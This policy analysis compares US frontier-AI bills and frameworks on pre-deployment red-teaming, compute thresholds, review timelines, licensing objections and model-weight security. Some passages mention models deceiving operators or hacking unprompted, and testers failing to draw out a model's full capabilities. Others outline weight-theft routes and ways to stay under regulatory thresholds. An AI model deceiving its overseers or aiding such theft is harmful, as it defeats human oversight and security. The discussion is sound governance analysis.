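Senator Hassan's office described the evaluation as a "take-home test." The Under Secretary would have a year from enactment to design it, the developer would run it on its own model, and the Under Secretary's office would assess the results with a standard rubric. This partly answers MIRI's complaint about homework, since the government would write the test and grade it. But the developer would still run the test unsupervised, and MIRI had warned that nobody yet knows how to measure whether testers have drawn out everything a model can do. A company that wants to pass has little reason to test thoroughly. The Under Secretary could demand additional materials, which might reveal a careless test.

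The test would compare a person's ability to create one of the listed threats using the model with a baseline, which is their ability to do so without access to any covered frontier model. For example, if 2 percent of a group with ordinary internet access succeed at a weapons-planning exercise, and 10 percent of a second group that also has the new model succeed, the model has raised the success rate by eight percentage points. The comparison would keep regulators from blaming a model for repeating information that is already publicly available.

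The office's assessment of a model's risk would depend heavily on how it set this baseline. The bill does not specify whether the person is a student or a trained virologist, and a model might help one far more than the other. Because the baseline excludes all covered models, a developer could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's equally dangerous one. But the baseline includes models below the threshold. As those improve, people can do more without a frontier model, so the baseline rises and each new frontier model appears to add less risk.

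The bill forbids the Under Secretary to require tests for anything beyond chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The tests could still cover some of MIRI's concerns. The definition of red-teaming includes "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" where they relate to those risks, so testers could examine whether a model would hack a computer without being told to. The Under Secretary could not require them to test whether it deceives its operators for an unrelated purpose.

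### From a license to a power to block

After running the test, the developer would send the Under Secretary the results and a written notice that it wanted to deploy the model. The Under Secretary "may initiate a review" but does not have to. A review would have to finish within 90 days of the office accepting the notice. If the review found that the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, the Under Secretary could prohibit deployment, and would have to explain why.

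The framework would have required a developer to obtain permission, so a model would have stayed off the market until the government acted, and an overworked licensing office would have delayed releases. S. 5616 requires no permission, so a developer can release a model if the government does nothing, even if the office is just too overworked to act.

Senator Hassan's office described this as a "presumption of approval." The phrase fairly describes how the process would work in practice, but it is not in the bill, so a company could not cite it in court as a rule the Under Secretary had broken. The bill also sets no special burden of proof for the government.

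The bill also drops the framework's tiers. It gives the Under Secretary express power to prohibit deployment, but not to license a model for vetted customers only. It also leaves unclear whether a developer that passed review for a monitored service would have to give a new notice before publishing the weights. The definition of "deploy" covers both kinds of release, which suggests that it would, but the framework's tiers would have settled the question.

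A developer that lost could ask for another review, appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, or do one after the other. If every stage took the full time allowed and the developer responded on the same day each time, the process would run like this:

- Day 0: The Under Secretary accepts the developer's notice.
- Day 90: The review ends.
- Day 95: The Under Secretary notifies the developer that it may not deploy the model, and the developer requests a rereview.
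- Day 185: The rereview ends.
- Day 190: The Under Secretary again prohibits deployment, and the developer appeals to the Secretary.
- Day 280: The Secretary decides.

That is a little over nine months. A developer that skipped the rereview and appealed directly would have an answer by day 185. Either route could take longer, because the clock starts only when the office accepts the notice, and the developer would need time to fix its model or prepare its case. The bill also sets no limit on the number of rereviews, each of which could add 95 days. Only a developer that contested a prohibition would face these delays, since one that passed would hear within 95 days.

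These deadlines look more valuable after June 2026, when the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model. Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that this was done with "no due process for the affected company."

### Could a developer release a model during the review?

The senators' text would probably let a developer release a model without waiting for approval. The developer must evaluate the model before deploying it and must notify the Under Secretary, but no provision requires it to wait for an answer. Section 9 bans deployment only of a model "that has been prohibited from deployment," so a company could give notice one day and release the model the next without breaking that ban.

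The bill calls the process a "pre-deployment review," so a court might infer that developers have to wait. The Under Secretary would also have to issue rules for the reviews within a year, and the Secretary could set timelines for the developer's duties, so either official might add a waiting period by regulation. But a developer that broke that rule would face only a fine, because the prison sentence applies only to models that the Under Secretary has already prohibited.

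An early release might not matter much if the model ran on the developer's own servers, because the Under Secretary could prohibit it and the developer would have to shut off access. If the developer published the weights, a prohibition would be useless once people had downloaded them. CFIUS, which the senators took as their example, can act late because the President can order a foreign buyer to sell an American company after a deal has closed. Nobody can reverse an open-weight release this way, so the bill needed an explicit waiting period at least for such releases.

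The penalties have a similar gap. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. The Under Secretary would fine anyone who broke any other rule up to $1 million a day. But the Under Secretary could prohibit a model only after a review, and a first review would begin when the developer gave notice. A company that never gave notice would risk fines and a lawsuit from the Attorney General, but its executives would not risk prison. The power to block a model would also end with the review. If researchers discovered six months after release that a model could help make a nerve agent, the office could not reopen the case under the bill.

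### Support for the bill

Two advocacy groups welcomed S. 5616 as soon as it appeared. In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Washington research organization, argued that the bill provided "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation." Green-Lowe liked that it combined a 90-day deadline and a presumption of approval with the threat of prison. The burden would indeed have been light for a developer whose model passed. The security claim is less convincing, because it depends on the office choosing to review each dangerous model and finishing before the developer releases it. Green-Lowe also expected a team of 50 technical experts, but 50 is only the maximum number of staff the office could hire outside civil service rules.

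Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on emerging technology, called the bill a major step forward. The group's announcement, MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, presented it as a safeguard against the misuse of frontier models and against their "misalignment," in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The bill addresses misalignment only when it leads to one of the listed threats. Brad Carson, the group's president, hoped the bill would become a "bipartisan launchpad" for the next Congress.

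By August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted considerably more. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but applies only to developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, which would exempt the medical software company that fine-tunes someone else's model. The plan adds loss of control, large-scale manipulation and the automation of AI research to the risks developers must address. It also counts internal use of a model as deployment, as MIRI's argument had implied it should, because a model can become dangerous before the public has access to it.

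The plan has no routine license either. Government examiners would continuously check developers against minimum safety standards. In an emergency, senior officials could halt training or recall a deployed model. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The judge would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold it.

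## The case against a federal license, and which models it would have reached

Both frameworks called for licensing advanced AI, but few models would have needed a license under both. Estimating how much computing power went into particular models and checking each model against the two definitions shows which ones each framework would have covered. This also helps in judging the case against licensing, because several objections are much stronger against one framework than the other.

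### Six examples under two definitions

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, three months after the Romney group released its framework. The model has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

operations, or 38 percent of the Romney group's threshold. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the computing power behind AI models, lists the same figure.

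OpenAI has not disclosed how many weights GPT-4 has, so Epoch estimated its training compute from the hardware and the training time. According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second, so in 95 days the chips could have performed about 6.4 × 10^25 operations. Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 implies that they ran at about a third of their maximum speed.

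The rule of thumb doesn't suit facial recognition, because an image network typically uses each weight many times on a single photograph. Suppose a network needs 25 billion operations to process one face, and three times as many to train on it. Training on 20 million photographs, 20 times each, would take 3 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of the threshold.

ESM3 is a specialized biology model that designs proteins. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, reported training it with about 10^24 operations. In mid-2025, Epoch searched for biology models trained with 10^25 operations or more and found none.

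Little is publicly known about the training compute of 2026 models, since AI companies usually keep it secret. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that this figure includes the training that follows the initial run. Anthropic's largest models may still have used more. The largest publicly known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 operations.

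| Model | Training operations | License under the 2023 framework? | License under the 2024 framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial-recognition model (hypothetical) | 3 × 10^19 | Yes | No |
| ESM3 | about 10^24 | Unclear | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Almost certainly | No |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | below 10^26 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

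Blumenthal and Hawley gave GPT-4 as their example of a model that needs a license, but it would not need one under the Romney group's framework. GPT-4 was trained with about a fifth of the threshold compute, and the framework applies only to models "developed in the future." It is unclear whether ESM3 would need a license under Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework, because they did not say whether designing proteins counts as a high-risk situation. ESM3 was trained with ten times the compute of the executive order's special threshold for biological models.

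### What a compute threshold misses

Of the models in the table, only Grok 4 would clearly have needed a license from the Romney group's oversight entity. Yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which took less computing power to train. Some observers told Transformer that xAI had made up for weaker algorithms by spending more.

OpenAI's models show the same problem. Each new GPT model had used far more compute than the one before, until GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, used less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI did not have enough chips for a much bigger run, and it had found that extra training in reasoning improved its models more cheaply. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If that is about right, OpenAI could have released GPT-5 without a license.

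A developer could also stay below the threshold deliberately. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn in a 2023 Stanford policy brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, that a company could train several models just under the line and combine their outputs. A company could also use distillation, in which it trains a very large "teacher" model, keeps it private, and trains a smaller "student" to imitate its answers. The student may inherit much of the teacher's ability for a fraction of the compute. The Romney group's framework would require the company to report and secure the teacher, but the license applies only on release, and the company would release only the student. S. 5616 refers to the "total quantity of compute power" used to train a model without specifying whether that includes the compute used to train its teacher.

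The threshold will also catch a growing number of models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Nobody outside the companies can check this projection, because there is no public count. The reporting duty in Biden's executive order would have given the government a count.

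Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a training-compute threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers, down from the 10^26 it called a starting point when it supported California's law on frontier models. McCandlish said the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), European Union law already uses 10^25, while California and New York use 10^26.

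A threshold of 10^25 would cover GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, along with many others. By mid-2025 Epoch had identified 33 models at or above that level, from twelve developers, including the start-up Inflection and the oil company Aramco. Only two of the 33, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26, and Epoch called the estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. A lower threshold therefore covers more of the capable models but makes the rule much broader, unless the rule exempts smaller companies, as Anthropic's proposal seems to.

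Another approach is to measure the model instead of the compute used to train it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies base voluntary limits on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Better algorithms lower the loss even when compute stays the same, so this measure would register progress that a count of operations misses. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A regulator relying on loss would have missed much of the improvement from the reasoning training that let OpenAI use less compute on GPT-5.

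A compute threshold is probably best used to decide which models the government examines first. The Romney group would have used it to limit which models needed a license, so a model below the threshold would have been exempt even if its developer knew it was dangerous.

### The argument for a license

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published by Markus Anderljung and colleagues in July 2023, makes the best-known case for government oversight of frontier models. It relies on three features of these models: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is hard to prevent after release, and the capabilities spread quickly to other developers. These features support acting before harm occurs, as the Romney group wanted to do. The paper treats licensing as one option, along with safety standards and a regulator with enforcement powers.

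Advocates of licensing disagreed about how many models to license. Axios (2023) reported that Microsoft wanted to require licenses for only a small number of very advanced models. Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* supported licenses for general-purpose models like GPT-4. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute (2023), two groups that campaign on AI, backed a tiered federal license similar to Blumenthal and Hawley's. They thought it was a mistake to choose between addressing present harms and preventing future catastrophes. Brookings, a Washington think tank, published a commentary that called licensing insufficient by itself, especially if it applied only above a certain scale.

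### Would a license protect the biggest companies?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published one of the earliest detailed arguments against licensing in June 2023. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they argue that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. If thousands of apps then depended on one model, attackers could exploit a single flaw in all of them. A job applicant rejected by one employer's AI screening tool might be rejected everywhere, because every employer would be using the same tool. The few remaining developers would also have great influence over what people can say to a chatbot and what they hear back.

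Opponents found it suspicious that leading AI companies were asking to be licensed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for a licensing agency in May 2023. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, that chief executives who seek such rules stand to profit from a government-protected cartel. Guha and colleagues raise the same concern more cautiously, citing research that occupational licensing can raise prices and reduce employment without necessarily improving quality.

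Blumenthal and Hawley had no good answer to this objection. Their framework has no exemption for small companies, and its four compliance programs have some fixed costs. A ten-person start-up with a facial-recognition product would need someone to run risk management and incident reporting, just as OpenAI would, but would have far less revenue to pay for it. When Axios asked about companies with fewer resources, Blumenthal said there was a way for them to comply but did not explain how.

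The objection is much weaker against the Romney group's framework. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and a run of 10^26 operations on the same chips would have cost about $370 million. A company that can raise that sum can also afford to apply for a license, which would add little to the costs that had already limited the number of developers at this level. The exception is a small company that S. 5616 would cover because it fine-tunes someone else's model.

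### Open-weight developers

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, objects to restricting access itself. He argues that licensing would be counterproductive because it concentrates power, and that society also needs the means to defend itself. On this view, the people who find and repair weaknesses in a hospital's software need good models as much as attackers do, and they may not work for a company on a list of vetted customers.

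The Blumenthal–Hawley framework has no rule on open-weight models. To keep a license, a developer must report adverse incidents, but a company that publishes its weights cannot see what happens on other people's computers. It is also unclear who is responsible after someone else modifies the model. An oversight body could ask developers to report only the incidents they know about, though the framework does not suggest this.

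The Romney group's license allowed open release in its lowest-risk tier. The license would not have affected open-weight models at first. None in Epoch's mid-2025 list is estimated to exceed the 10^26 threshold, so Meta could have published Llama 3.1 405B without seeking permission. Once open-weight models exceed the threshold, however, few might qualify for the lowest-risk tier, especially if regulators followed MIRI's advice to disregard safety fine-tuning. Howard would see this as the government deciding who may have powerful tools. The Romney group could reply that the government has good reason to be strict before a model's release because it cannot recall the model afterward.

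### Cheap training and foreign training

Licensing laws do not directly stop people who ignore them. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that catching these people by monitoring data centers for large training runs would require increasingly intrusive surveillance as training costs fell. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. They also estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open models, could be trained for less than $1 million, using 384 chips for 60 days.

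The 2023 framework might have required a license for Falcon as a sophisticated general-purpose model, which makes Falcon a good example against that framework. It is a poor example against the 2024 framework because, even at maximum speed, its 384 A100 chips could have performed only about 6 × 10^23 operations in 60 days, less than one percent of the 10^26 threshold. To reach that threshold in the time OpenAI took to train GPT-4, a developer would need about 120,000 A100s, or some 40,000 of the newer H100s. Few companies can supply that many. According to Epoch AI, five of them held around 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so the government could learn a lot by requiring reports from a small number of sellers.

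The Romney group's hardware rules left a gap that an evasive developer could have used. S. 5616 requires reports only on data centers that can perform at least 10^20 operations per second. A slightly smaller data center, running at a third of its maximum speed, would complete 10^26 operations in about five weeks. An American company could therefore train a covered model in a data center that nobody had to report, since the bill's know-your-customer rules apply only to foreign buyers. The framework's broader duty to report large-scale use might have exposed such a run, and Congress could have closed the gap by lowering the reporting threshold.

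Falling compute requirements are harder to legislate against. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a compute threshold might be more practical than licensing every model, but expect it to gain a few years at most. The delay may be shorter. With algorithms improving threefold a year, a capability that first takes 5 × 10^26 operations will fall below the threshold in about a year and a half. In that time, for example, companies can fix vulnerable software and governments can stockpile vaccines, provided they treat the first license review as a warning.

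Foreign developers are a bigger problem for both frameworks. About 72 percent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. An American license would therefore reach most large training runs but miss some important ones. The same newsletter describes a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. S. 5616 would cover a foreign frontier model that Americans can use, but the Under Secretary could hardly stop people from downloading one from a server in another country.

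Narayanan and Kapoor's two main objections, that a license would be unenforceable and that it would concentrate power, partly conflict. If nobody can enforce a license, it cannot keep competitors out of the market, so it should not concentrate power. Both objections could be partly true if law-abiding American companies complied while foreign and criminal developers did not. That would be the worst outcome for supporters of licensing, and it is more likely under the 2023 framework, which would have required licenses for many models that are cheap to build.

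### Tests, staff and legal authority

A regulator must be able to recognize a dangerous model to refuse it a license, but fewer than one percent of new AI PhDs were choosing government jobs over private-sector salaries. Guha and colleagues estimate that it would take months, if not years, to set up a licensing agency with eligibility criteria and testing standards. They also doubt that a new agency would help, because many agencies already regulate AI in their own fields and would compete with it for authority. Their objection to a new agency applies to Blumenthal and Hawley's independent body and to one of the Romney group's four options, but much less to the office that S. 5616 would create in the Commerce Department.

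Supporters of licensing often take the Food and Drug Administration as a model. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that its approval system would transfer easily to frontier AI. One difficulty is defining the product. A drug company tests a particular molecule for a particular disease, and the molecule stays the same after approval. An AI developer may update a general-purpose model every few weeks, and customers use it for things nobody tested. The second difficulty is deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot assign reliable probabilities to the possible harms. A drug regulator can compare heart attacks in two groups of patients, but nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted pandemics.

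This objection affects the Romney group most, since its license depends on a finding that a model's safeguards are sufficient. Blumenthal and Hawley's oversight body could check only that a company has a testing program and let the company choose the tests. That would be easy to administer, but it might become what Guha and colleagues call a hollow solution, in which auditors act as rubber stamps.

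Instead of a license, Guha and colleagues recommend reporting of adverse events, government supervision of private auditors, and stronger powers for existing agencies. Blumenthal and Hawley had already included incident reports and audits, so the two sides disagree largely about whether to attach these duties to a license. To prevent biological attacks, Guha and colleagues suggest tighter regulation of the laboratories a terrorist would need. This is sensible with or without a license, because it also works against people who use foreign or stolen models. There is no equivalent measure for cyberattacks, which require only a computer.

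A licensing law would also face challenges in court. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, conclude that the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs but does not rule out regulation. The First Amendment risk is probably greatest for open-weight releases, since a developer could argue that the license requires permission to publish. Vague wording would also be a problem, because federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute after the Supreme Court's June 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*. If Congress enacted a phrase like "sophisticated general-purpose" without defining it, a judge could overrule the agency on which models need a license.

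### A 90-day review when models come out every two weeks

On November 18, 2026, Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. S. 5616 would allow 90 days for each review. If all four models had been above the threshold and Google had submitted each one on its release date, it would have submitted the fourth about six weeks before the deadline for reviewing the first.

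The office could review several models at once, so Google would not have to release fewer of them. Each would just come out later. But the reviewers would have a lot to do. At four submissions every 49 days, with each review taking the full 90 days, the office would have about

(4 ÷ 49) × 90 ≈ 7

of Google's models under review at any time. Five companies working at that pace would have more than 35. That would be a heavy load even for an office with its full 50 specially recruited staff and others on loan. Since reviews are optional, the Under Secretary could skip some, but those models would come out unexamined.

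The delay matters more now than when the senators wrote the bill. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If American companies waited 95 days for each decision, the longest a first review could take, their customers might get a new model less than a month before a comparable open-weight model appeared. The lead might shrink less if open-weight developers learn from the closed models' outputs, because they would also have to wait for those models to be released.

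The Blumenthal–Hawley framework might suit frequent releases better, though it is stricter in other ways. If its license belongs to the company, as the four programs suggest, a developer in good standing could release a new model without a new application. The Romney group's framework requires a license before each frontier model is released and sets no deadline for the decision, so the wait could be longer than under S. 5616.

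A faster process for updates would solve much of this problem. A developer could show that a new version adds little risk beyond that of a version the office had already reviewed, and the office could reserve the full 90-day review for models with substantially new abilities. S. 5616 makes that comparison difficult because its baseline excludes every covered model, so the developer of a slightly improved version would have to account for all of its predecessor's risk again.

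## What each proposal would have done to protect model weights

A release license governs only what a developer does with its own model, so protecting weights from theft requires a separate rule on how developers store and handle them. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework has no such rule. The Romney group's framework has one clause on the subject, which S. 5616 expanded into a duty backed by fines.

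### The 2023 framework: controls on transfer

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework, as AGORA reproduces it, does not mention cybersecurity, theft or weights. This is surprising because the two senators had demanded three months earlier that Meta explain the LLaMA leak, and in July Amodei had asked their subcommittee for mandatory security standards.

The national security part would apply export controls and sanctions to transfers to adversaries and to countries engaged in gross human rights violations. Under an export control, anyone who wants to send a controlled item abroad must ask the government for permission, which it can refuse. This can stop an American company from selling its model to a Chinese customer, because the company has offices, bank accounts and executives in the United States. It would do little to stop a hacker working for a foreign intelligence service, who would not ask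 for permission and whom American courts can rarely reach.

The controls would have done little about the LLaMA leak either. Meta gave the weights to researchers it had approved, and the framework would have allowed Meta to send them to an American university. Once the file was on BitTorrent, people in any country could download it. Prosecutors might have been able to bring an extra charge against the uploader, which could deter some insiders, but nobody could have recalled the copies.

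The licensing part of the framework could be used to require security, since an auditor checking a company's risk management program might reasonably ask how the company protects its weights. But the framework does not define risk management, so a company could answer that its program covers only harm from its products, such as biased decisions or dangerous advice.

Licensed companies would also have to report adverse incidents, which might well include a theft of weights. The Romney group's framework and S. 5616 do require security, but neither explicitly requires companies to report a theft.

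### The 2024 framework: a clause on leaks and theft

The Romney group's framework would have required developers to "adhere to cybersecurity standards to ensure models are not leaked prematurely or stolen," according to AGORA's copy. This requirement would have applied during development, before a developer needed a license.

That timing matters because much of the danger comes before release. RAND lists five environments where a company has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, service to customers over the internet, and installation on a customer's own machines. A thief can copy the weights in any of the first three before the developer has asked for permission to release the model. If a license were the only safeguard, a foreign government might already be running the model while the oversight entity was still deciding whether to approve it.

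The word "prematurely" suggests that the senators were also thinking of models that developers planned to release anyway. In January 2024, between the two frameworks, the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that reportedly came close to GPT-4's performance. A leak like that would defeat the framework's licensing tiers, because a model that an oversight entity might want to limit to vetted customers would already have had the widest possible release.

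The clause does not name a security standard, choose an agency to write one, or specify which thieves the standard should stop. It says developers "could be required" to report on their security, so even reporting is optional.

The oversight entity also probably could not refuse a license because of poor security. The evaluation would cover only whether "the frontier model has incorporated sufficient safeguards" against the four risks. An official could argue that a dangerous model on a poorly defended server is not safe, since a thief can remove its refusals. The developer would reply that locks and firewalls are the company's safeguards, not ones the model has incorporated, and the wording favors that reading.

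The framework has another gap after release. A license for vetted customers might let a bank or laboratory run the model on its own machines, which would then hold a full copy of the weights. The customer would have passed some kind of vetting, but the cybersecurity clause applies to developers, so the framework does not require the customer to guard its copy.

### S. 5616: who would set the standard, and who would check

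Section 7 of the Senate bill gives the main job to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps defend government networks and critical infrastructure. CISA would work with the National Security Agency (NSA), NIST and the new review office in the Commerce Department to "develop or identify" standards for safeguarding "model weights and other sensitive information." The NSA would be a useful partner because it breaks into foreign networks and studies how other governments do the same.

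The word "identify" means that CISA could adopt an existing standard. The bill suggests that the agency draw on joint cybersecurity bulletins, and the NSA had published a plausible candidate, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, the day before the Romney group released its framework. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND report, lists this guidance among the standards that AI companies already use. Different companies also rely on general standards from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization, and on RAND's own work. This variety is a good argument for section 7, because customers and regulators cannot easily compare companies that use different standards.

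The phrase "other sensitive information" would let CISA cover the techniques developers use to train models, as well as the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways of stealing these techniques, some of which require only a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A standard for protecting the techniques would therefore have to address how employees talk and work as well as how servers store files.

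Section 8(c) requires developers to implement CISA's standards and report to the Under Secretary on their implementation. A company that failed to comply would face a fine of up to $1 million a day. Under Section 5(a)(2), the reporting procedures "may also include ways for the Office to verify such implementation."

The weakness of S. 5616 is the word "may," which leaves verification to the Under Secretary's discretion. Mitch and Malone's team examined security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that effective systems need a capable lead institution, clear requirements, verification and enforcement, and that companies comply less when any of these is weak. The bill has the three elements besides verification, at least on paper. For a government-run system, the team suggests audits, in-person inspections and tests in which government hackers try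 to break in. Without similar checks, the office would depend on companies' own reports.

The optional review before deployment would give the office another chance to check a developer's security. Section 5(d) requires the Under Secretary, when reviewing a model, to ensure that the developer complies with every other requirement of the act, including the security standards. But the office could prohibit deployment only if it found that the model itself posed one of the listed risks. Poor security might support such a finding for a model that could help build a weapon. For a less dangerous model, the office could fine the developer but probably could not block the release.

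Section 7 also sets no deadline for CISA to write the security standards, although the Under Secretary would have a year to write the reporting procedures and the red-teaming standards. Developers would have no security standards to implement until CISA finished. The Secretary of Commerce could set timelines for the developers' duties but not for CISA's.

### Would the duty have covered an unreleased model?

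S. 5616's test of whether a model "is accessible to users in the United States" complicates security as well as reviews before release, because a developer could argue that it had no duty yet to protect the weights of a model in training. The compute threshold raises a similar problem. Halfway through a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, a checkpoint has used only 7.5 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, but a thief could still use it.

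Other parts of the bill, however, suggest that a model can be covered before release. The definition of a developer includes a person "taking steps to initiate a training run" of a covered model. Those words would have almost no effect if a model became covered only on release. The red-teaming standards also apply during development and training, and the evaluation is for people "seeking to deploy" a covered model, so a model can be covered before they deploy it.

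The literal reading also produces an absurd result for open-weight models. A company would have no duty to guard the weights while they were secret, and the duty would begin only when it published them. At that point, as RAND observes, there is nothing left to guard. A court would avoid this result if it read the test, for both security and the reviews, to include models that a developer intends to release to Americans.

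It is harder to tell whether the standards would cover a model that its developer never plans to release, such as one kept private to train smaller models. Section 8(c) applies to any developer of a covered model, and section 7 refers to safeguarding "artificial intelligence model weights" without limiting this to covered models. The standards could therefore extend to a company's private models once it offered Americans one model above the threshold. The gap would remain for a company that had not yet released a covered model, such as a well-funded start-up on its first large training run. The drafters could have closed it by applying the duty to any model above the threshold that a company trains or stores in the United States.

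### S. 2938: a second copy of the weights

Unlike their framework, Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill mentions model weights, but only to let the Secretary of Energy request them for testing, according to the U.S. Senate text. The bill does not require developers to secure their weights, and it sets no rules for how the Energy Department would guard the copies it received.

RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes finding additional, less secure copies. A company may defend its main servers well and still lose the model because someone left a copy elsewhere. The Department of Energy might be better at security than many AI companies, since it has guarded nuclear weapons secrets for decades and the bill provides for classified testing. But a second copy adds risk even if the department protects it better than the developer protects the first. Suppose a thief has a 5 percent chance each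 year of stealing the developer's copy and, independently, a 2 percent chance of stealing the department's. The chance of losing at least one is

1 − (0.95 × 0.98) = 6.9 percent.

A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights. A department that held the weights of every frontier developer would also be a more attractive target than any single company.

A developer that thought the department's security was poor could argue that testers did not need the weights, because the bill lets the Secretary request only material "necessary to carry out the program." If it lost that argument and still withheld the weights, it would face the bill's deployment ban and daily fines. The department could avoid the problem by testing models on the developer's premises, which the bill neither prohibits nor requires.

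S. 5616 could also have created extra copies of model weights. The evaluation may include an assessment of the weights, and the Under Secretary can demand any additional materials needed for a review. The bill requires the office to write procedures for protecting proprietary and sensitive information, but they cover information that companies provide under the act's "reporting requirements," and it is not clear that this includes weights handed over for a review.

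### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report gives a way to measure what these provisions would have achieved. It came out shortly after the Romney group's framework and about six months before S. 5616. Jeff Alstott, who had testified at the September 2023 hearing on emerging threats, was one of its six authors. They interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. Some methods are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable to take remote control of a computer.

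The report then defines five security levels (SLs) by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, records of who has used sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of all copies, outside security reviews |
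| SL3 | Cybercrime groups, well-resourced terrorists and the company's own employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, a program to detect insider threats |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption while the model runs |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

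The hardware limits at SL4 rely on the size of the weights. Suppose a model fills two terabytes, and a machine serving 1,000 users sends out 400 kilobytes of text a second. If the hardware permits no more than that, a thief who takes over the machine's whole output needs

(2 × 10^12) ÷ (4 × 10^5) = 5 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 58 days, to copy the weights. That gives the company time to notice. But a large developer has many machines, and a thief who controlled 100 of them could take a different part of the weights from each and finish in about 14 hours. RAND's experts argued over this measure. Some thought that it was extremely useful and cost little, while others thought it ineffective and a serious burden on legitimate use.

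The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more about each higher level. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies.

### Which level would the texts have required?

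The Blumenthal–Hawley framework would not have required any of these levels, so a company with SL1 security could have held a license. The framework names China and Russia as the countries to keep models away from, but stopping their intelligence services would take SL4 or SL5.

The Romney group's clause is harder to match to a security level. Taken literally, standards that "ensure" nobody steals a model would have to defeat every attacker, which would require SL5 or better, and no company could have met that requirement. The oversight entity would have had to choose a realistic level without guidance from the framework.

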